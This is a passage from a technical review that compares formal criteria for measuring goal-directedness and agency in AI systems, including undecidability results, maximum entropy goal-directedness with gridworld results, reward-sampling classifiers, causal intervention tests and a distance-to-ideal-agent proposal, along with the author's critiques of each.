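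Rice's theorem covers any criterion that classifies all programs by their policies, including "g(π) is at least 100". It doesn't cover properties of the code. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't rule out the kind of definition Filan hopes for, one that could be checked against source code, as long as the definition can give different answers for two programs that behave identically. The theorem also doesn't apply to a finite table of actions, because a procedure can check every entry.

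Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply the theorem to whether an arbitrary AI model's outputs meet a given standard. They conclude that designers should build the guarantee into the architecture instead of testing for it afterwards, and that the system should always stop after finitely many steps. This is reasonable, since the theorem rules out a test that works for all programs but not a proof about one program designed to be easy to analyse. Guaranteed stopping isn't enough, though, by an argument worked out here. A program can take a number n, run another program P for n steps, and misbehave if and only if P has stopped by then. It always finishes, but deciding whether it misbehaves for some n means deciding whether P ever stops.

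*Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (Azadi, 2025) makes the stronger claim that autonomy itself implies undecidability. Azadi defines an autonomous agent as one that has internal states not fully determined by its current inputs, acts partly from its own internal logic, and can read from and write to its environment. The proof constructs an agent that simulates a universal machine, using the environment as its memory tape. Determining whether the agent and environment will ever reach a certain state then requires solving the halting problem.

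This shows that some systems meeting the definition have undecidable futures, but not that all of them do. A thermostat that starts heating at 18 degrees and stops at 22 seems to meet the three conditions, because its action at 20 degrees depends on whether it was already heating. If the thermostat and the room have finitely many states and follow fixed rules, they eventually repeat a state, and simulating them until then shows every state they will reach. Azadi's theorem about computing power adds the condition that the agent can achieve arbitrary goals. He counts "simulate a universal machine" among these goals, which assumes most of the conclusion.

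Undecidability doesn't distinguish agents from other systems either. Azadi uses Rule 110, a row of cells that update according to their neighbours, as an example of a process with no predictive shortcut. Rule 110 can simulate any program, but few people would attribute a goal to it. Azadi also acknowledges that his framework often assumes unlimited resources, which real systems lack.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

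The remaining criteria avoid these obstacles by considering fewer goals or a simpler alternative to goals. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* defines maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For each expected utility that some policy could achieve, the method takes the most random policy that achieves it. These policies serve as models of an agent that pursues U with varying competence and is otherwise as unpredictable as possible. MEG measures how much better the best of these models m predicts the system's actions than blind guessing does:

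MEG_U(π) = max over m of E_π[ Σ (ln m(action | observation) − ln(1/A)) ],

where A is the number of available actions and the sum covers all decisions.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it with probability 0.8. The best model also assigns 0.8 to moving towards the cheese. Its average log-probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a model that assigns 0.5 to each move, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

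Each model gives an action with value Q a probability proportional to e^(βQ), so mistakes that lose more value are less likely. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the model approaches perfect play. Doubling all utilities halves the best β and leaves the score unchanged. If β were not adjusted in this way, the mouse would look more goal-directed towards "twice the utility of cheese" than towards cheese.

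If the goal is unknown, MEG takes the highest score over a class of utility functions. The class can't include every function of the system's actions, because every deterministic policy would then reach the maximum, as with U_π. MacDermott and colleagues prevent this by letting utility depend only on chosen variables, such as the mouse's position, and not on its actions. They mention penalising complex utility functions as an alternative. The first method requires no measure of program length, but someone has to choose the variables, and the score may be misleadingly low if the system pursues something they left out.

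They also prove that if a system can affect a target only through some intermediate variables, it scores at least as high for those variables as for the target. A system that pursues a goal for next week must therefore also look goal-directed about tomorrow. This makes goals easier to detect, but it also means we can't tell from a high score whether the system ultimately wants something or only needs it along the way.

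### Computing MEG on a grid

The algorithm applies to Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. It starts with a guess for β and works backwards from the last step to calculate a value for every action:

Q(now) = E[ U(now) + (1/β) · ln Σ e^(β · Q(next)) ],

where the sum covers the next available actions. It then compares the expected utility of the real policy with that of the model. If the real policy earns more, the algorithm raises β, and if it earns less, the algorithm lowers β. For a known goal there are no misleading local peaks, so this converges on the right answer. For an unknown goal, the algorithm adjusts a neural network that represents the utility function at the same time. That search can get stuck, so its result is only a lower bound.

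The experiments use a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top row. The agent starts at the top left and tries to reach the top right, while wind pushes it one square up with probability 0.3. The agent gains 10 points per step at the goal, loses 10 at the cliff, and loses 1 on every other square. One experiment tests optimal policies as the goal area grows from one square to four. Another tests policies that depart from the optimal action at a rate set by ε.

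| Policy | MEG, known goal | MEG, unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal of 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal of 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal of 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| ε = 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| ε = 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| ε = 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| ε = 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |

With a known goal, the score mostly falls as the goal gets easier, because more policies do well and success is weaker evidence. The score stays high when the goal is unknown, because the policy always heads for the nearest goal squares and so fits a narrower goal. The first row also illustrates the lower bound. If the network can represent the true reward, the unknown-goal score should be at least 37.8, but the search found only 34.3.

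The drop to 2.4 at ε = 0.1 is surprisingly steep. A likely reason (this report's inference) is that the models assign low probability to mistakes that lose a lot of utility, while the tested policies make mistakes as often beside the cliff as elsewhere. The models can fit those mistakes only with a low β, which predicts little. The unknown-goal version can instead fit them with a utility function under which falling off the cliff hardly matters. It would then count an error as a preference, as Kosoy's measure does with the chess player who never castles.

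One critic objected that a system can reach the maximum score only if the optimal policy is unique. In an example made up for this report, two of four actions are equally good and a system always takes the first. The best model gives each of the two a probability of one half, so the system scores ln 2 (0.69) per decision instead of ln 4 (1.39). The reply was that the score should be lower in such cases, because success is more likely to be an accident when many policies succeed, and under a constant utility function every policy is optimal. This answers the objection when the goal is known, but when it is unknown, a utility function that prefers the first action's result restores the full 1.39, so an arbitrary habit can count as part of the goal.

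MEG also depends on the situations a system encounters. Two policies that differ only in their first move can end up in different parts of the grid and receive very different scores. Although MEG scores behaviour, a record of that behaviour isn't enough to compute it, because the algorithm has to try other policies in the same environment.

### Sampling goals and policies

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* asks whether a policy is more likely to come from optimising a random goal or from choosing actions at random. Xu and Rivera define

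G(π) = P(π | random reward function) / P(π | random policy).

The numerator of G is the probability of getting a policy by drawing a reward for every transition between states and then finding an optimal policy. The denominator is the policy's probability when all policies are equally likely. Counting the reward functions that favour a given policy is impractical, so Xu and Rivera generate equal numbers of policies in both ways and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a policy a probability p of having come from a reward function, Bayes' rule gives G = p/(1 − p).

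For instance, ten states with four actions each allow 4^10, or 1,048,576, deterministic policies. If random rewards produced a particular policy once in 10,000 draws (a made-up rate), G would be about 105 and a perfect classifier would output 0.99.

A stricter version draws *sparse* rewards, which are zero or nearly zero for most transitions. It measures a goal's simplicity by sparsity instead of description length. The two measures can give different results, since "reward every move to the right" has a short description but is not sparse.

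Xu and Rivera say their method has the same structure as Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices, whose definition they call more elegant. Their method replaces the weights in the agent mixture with equal weights on reward functions, and roughly approximates the device mixture with equal weights on policies. The approximation loses an important distinction, because it gives "always take the first action" no more weight than a patternless list of actions. The numerator also changes what is measured, because it favours policies that are optimal for many reward functions. A system that competently pursues one unusual goal can therefore score low.

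Xu and Rivera had mixed results using classifiers to identify a policy's origin. They generated 10,000 small decision problems in which the agent could always stay where it was. The most useful feature was how often the policy stayed in the same state, followed by how many other states it could reach. Optimal policies stayed in place less often and could reach more states. In less structured problems, optimal policies were spread almost evenly over all policies, so the classifier had little to detect. The classifiers they tried also failed to distinguish sparse rewards from dense ones.

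They then trained 100 policies on Taxi, a simulated task of picking up and delivering passengers, half with sparse rewards and half with dense ones. The classifiers learned to separate the two groups, but tests on new policies were inconclusive. Policies that searched ahead, which Xu and Rivera expected to score higher, got less confident ratings than ordinary trained ones. In another test, they altered trained policies so that half the time a policy would have stayed put, it moved instead. The altered policies scored higher than the originals. Random changes shouldn't make a policy more goal-directed, so the classifier was probably responding to movement itself.

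In the last experiment, Xu and Rivera fine-tuned copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, with feedback on one token (a word or part of a word) per text, on ten tokens, or on all of them. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations correctly ranked new copies, fine-tuned on a different set of problems, by how sparse their feedback had been. This shows that the form of training leaves a detectable trace, but not that models trained on sparse feedback pursue goals. The classifier also relies on internal data instead of behaviour.

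### Changing what actions do

In *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) summarise a criterion that uses experiments instead of a prior. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

In their example, a mouse on ice chooses left or right. It goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.7 and choosing left with probability 0.3. If an experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, these numbers swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will go left.

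The test distinguishes ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position on one occasion, from mechanisms, such as the slipperiness of the ice or the mouse's policy. The experimenter changes one mechanism, holds the others fixed and checks whether the policy changes. A further test identifies the goal. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so the ice mattered to it only as a means of getting the cheese. The mechanism that places the cheese affects the policy directly, so the cheese is the goal.

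The rock that happens to fit its pipe fails this test, because widening the pipe doesn't change the rock. *Discovering Agents* points out another advantage of the test over compression. A single choice between two actions already has a very short description, so a goal can't shorten it much, but an experimenter can still see whether the choice changes.

The experiments are demanding because the change has to last and the system has to be able to learn about it. *Discovering Agents* suggests placing the mouse in the same situation repeatedly. A change to a mechanism then applies to every trial, whereas a change to an ordinary variable affects a single trial after learning has finished. A critic noted that people can revise a policy after one event, which blurs this distinction. In a finite experiment, adaptation in the right direction is evidence of an agent, but a failure to adapt may only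 mean that the system didn't notice the change (the report's own observation).

The criterion excludes some systems that people might call optimizers. If a thermostat's heater were changed to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, so the thermostat isn't an agent. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built the thermostat differently had they known the heater would cool the room. A training process can be an agent while the fixed policy it produces usually isn't. AlphaGo's policy network, for example, would fail the test after training, even if it played well.

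MacDermott and colleagues object that nothing in the definition determines which variables are mechanisms. The same causal model of a mouse contains an agent or not depending on whether someone labels some variables as mechanisms. They also prefer to treat agency as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. One of Kenton's co-authors has replied to critics that repeated trials provide a natural way to separate the variables. He also said that the experiments are valuable mainly because they make claims about agents precise, even when nobody can run the experiments. That is a fair defence of the definition, but it means the criterion isn't yet a practical method for finding agents.

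### Distance to an ideal agent

*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes scoring a system by its distance from an "ideal agentic function". This function is a weighted sum of curiosity and empowerment, plus a third term for the goals of any optimizers inside the system. Curiosity concerns errors in the system's predictions, and empowerment measures how much its actions can influence later states.

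Kapelko measures the distance with a method called STARC. Two reward functions can look different but favour the same policies, for example if one is twice the other. STARC removes such differences, scales both functions to a standard size and calculates how far apart they are. He claims that this can detect mesa-optimizers, meaning optimizers that arise inside a system during training, by how close they are to the ideal.

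The claim has little support. Kapelko reports no experiments and concedes that his definition of an agent rests on "rather weak formal grounds". The following objections are this report's own:

- Calculating the distance requires the system's reward function. Finding that function from behaviour is the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be underdetermined, and STARC doesn't solve it.
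- The ideal is one particular goal, so the distance measures what a system wants instead of whether it wants anything. A program that skilfully works towards its own shutdown could be far from the ideal.
- The definition is circular. A mesa-optimizer is a function close to the ideal, but the ideal includes a term for mesa-optimizers.
- STARC compares rewards for single transitions between states. Curiosity depends on what the system has already learned, and Kapelko himself insists that an agent's history can't be broken down into such states.
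- He describes agents as minimising the weighted sum. With positive weights, they would minimise their influence over the future, the opposite of what he intends.

Kapelko also infers that agency is likely to emerge during the training of large models because the ideal function is smooth and convex. Even if it is, those properties would make the function easy to optimise as a training objective, but they don't imply that training for a different objective would optimise it too.

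### What each substitute gives up

| Criterion | Goals considered | Penalty on complex goals | Needed besides a record of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEG, known goal | One, chosen in advance | None | Ability to run other policies in the environment |
| MEG, unknown goal | Functions of chosen variables | None | The same |
| Xu and Rivera's sampling | Random rewards for states or transitions | Sparsity instead of length | Many example policies, or internal activations for language models |
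| Kenton and colleagues' test | Variables in a causal model | None | Lasting changes that the system can learn about |
| Kapelko's distance | One fixed ideal | None | The system's reward function |

MEG and the sampling method also omit the comparison with simple rules that have no goal. In the earlier example, a triangle moves right ten times along a corridor. If the goal makes "right" the only best move, MEG gives this path 10 × ln 4, or 13.9, which corresponds to odds of about a million to one over blind guessing. By this report's own calculation, replacing blind guessing with a short list of simple rules that gives "keep going right" a tenth of the weight reduces the goal's advantage to at most ln 10, or 2.3, which corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. This calculation requires neither K nor a universal prior, but someone has to write the list of rules.
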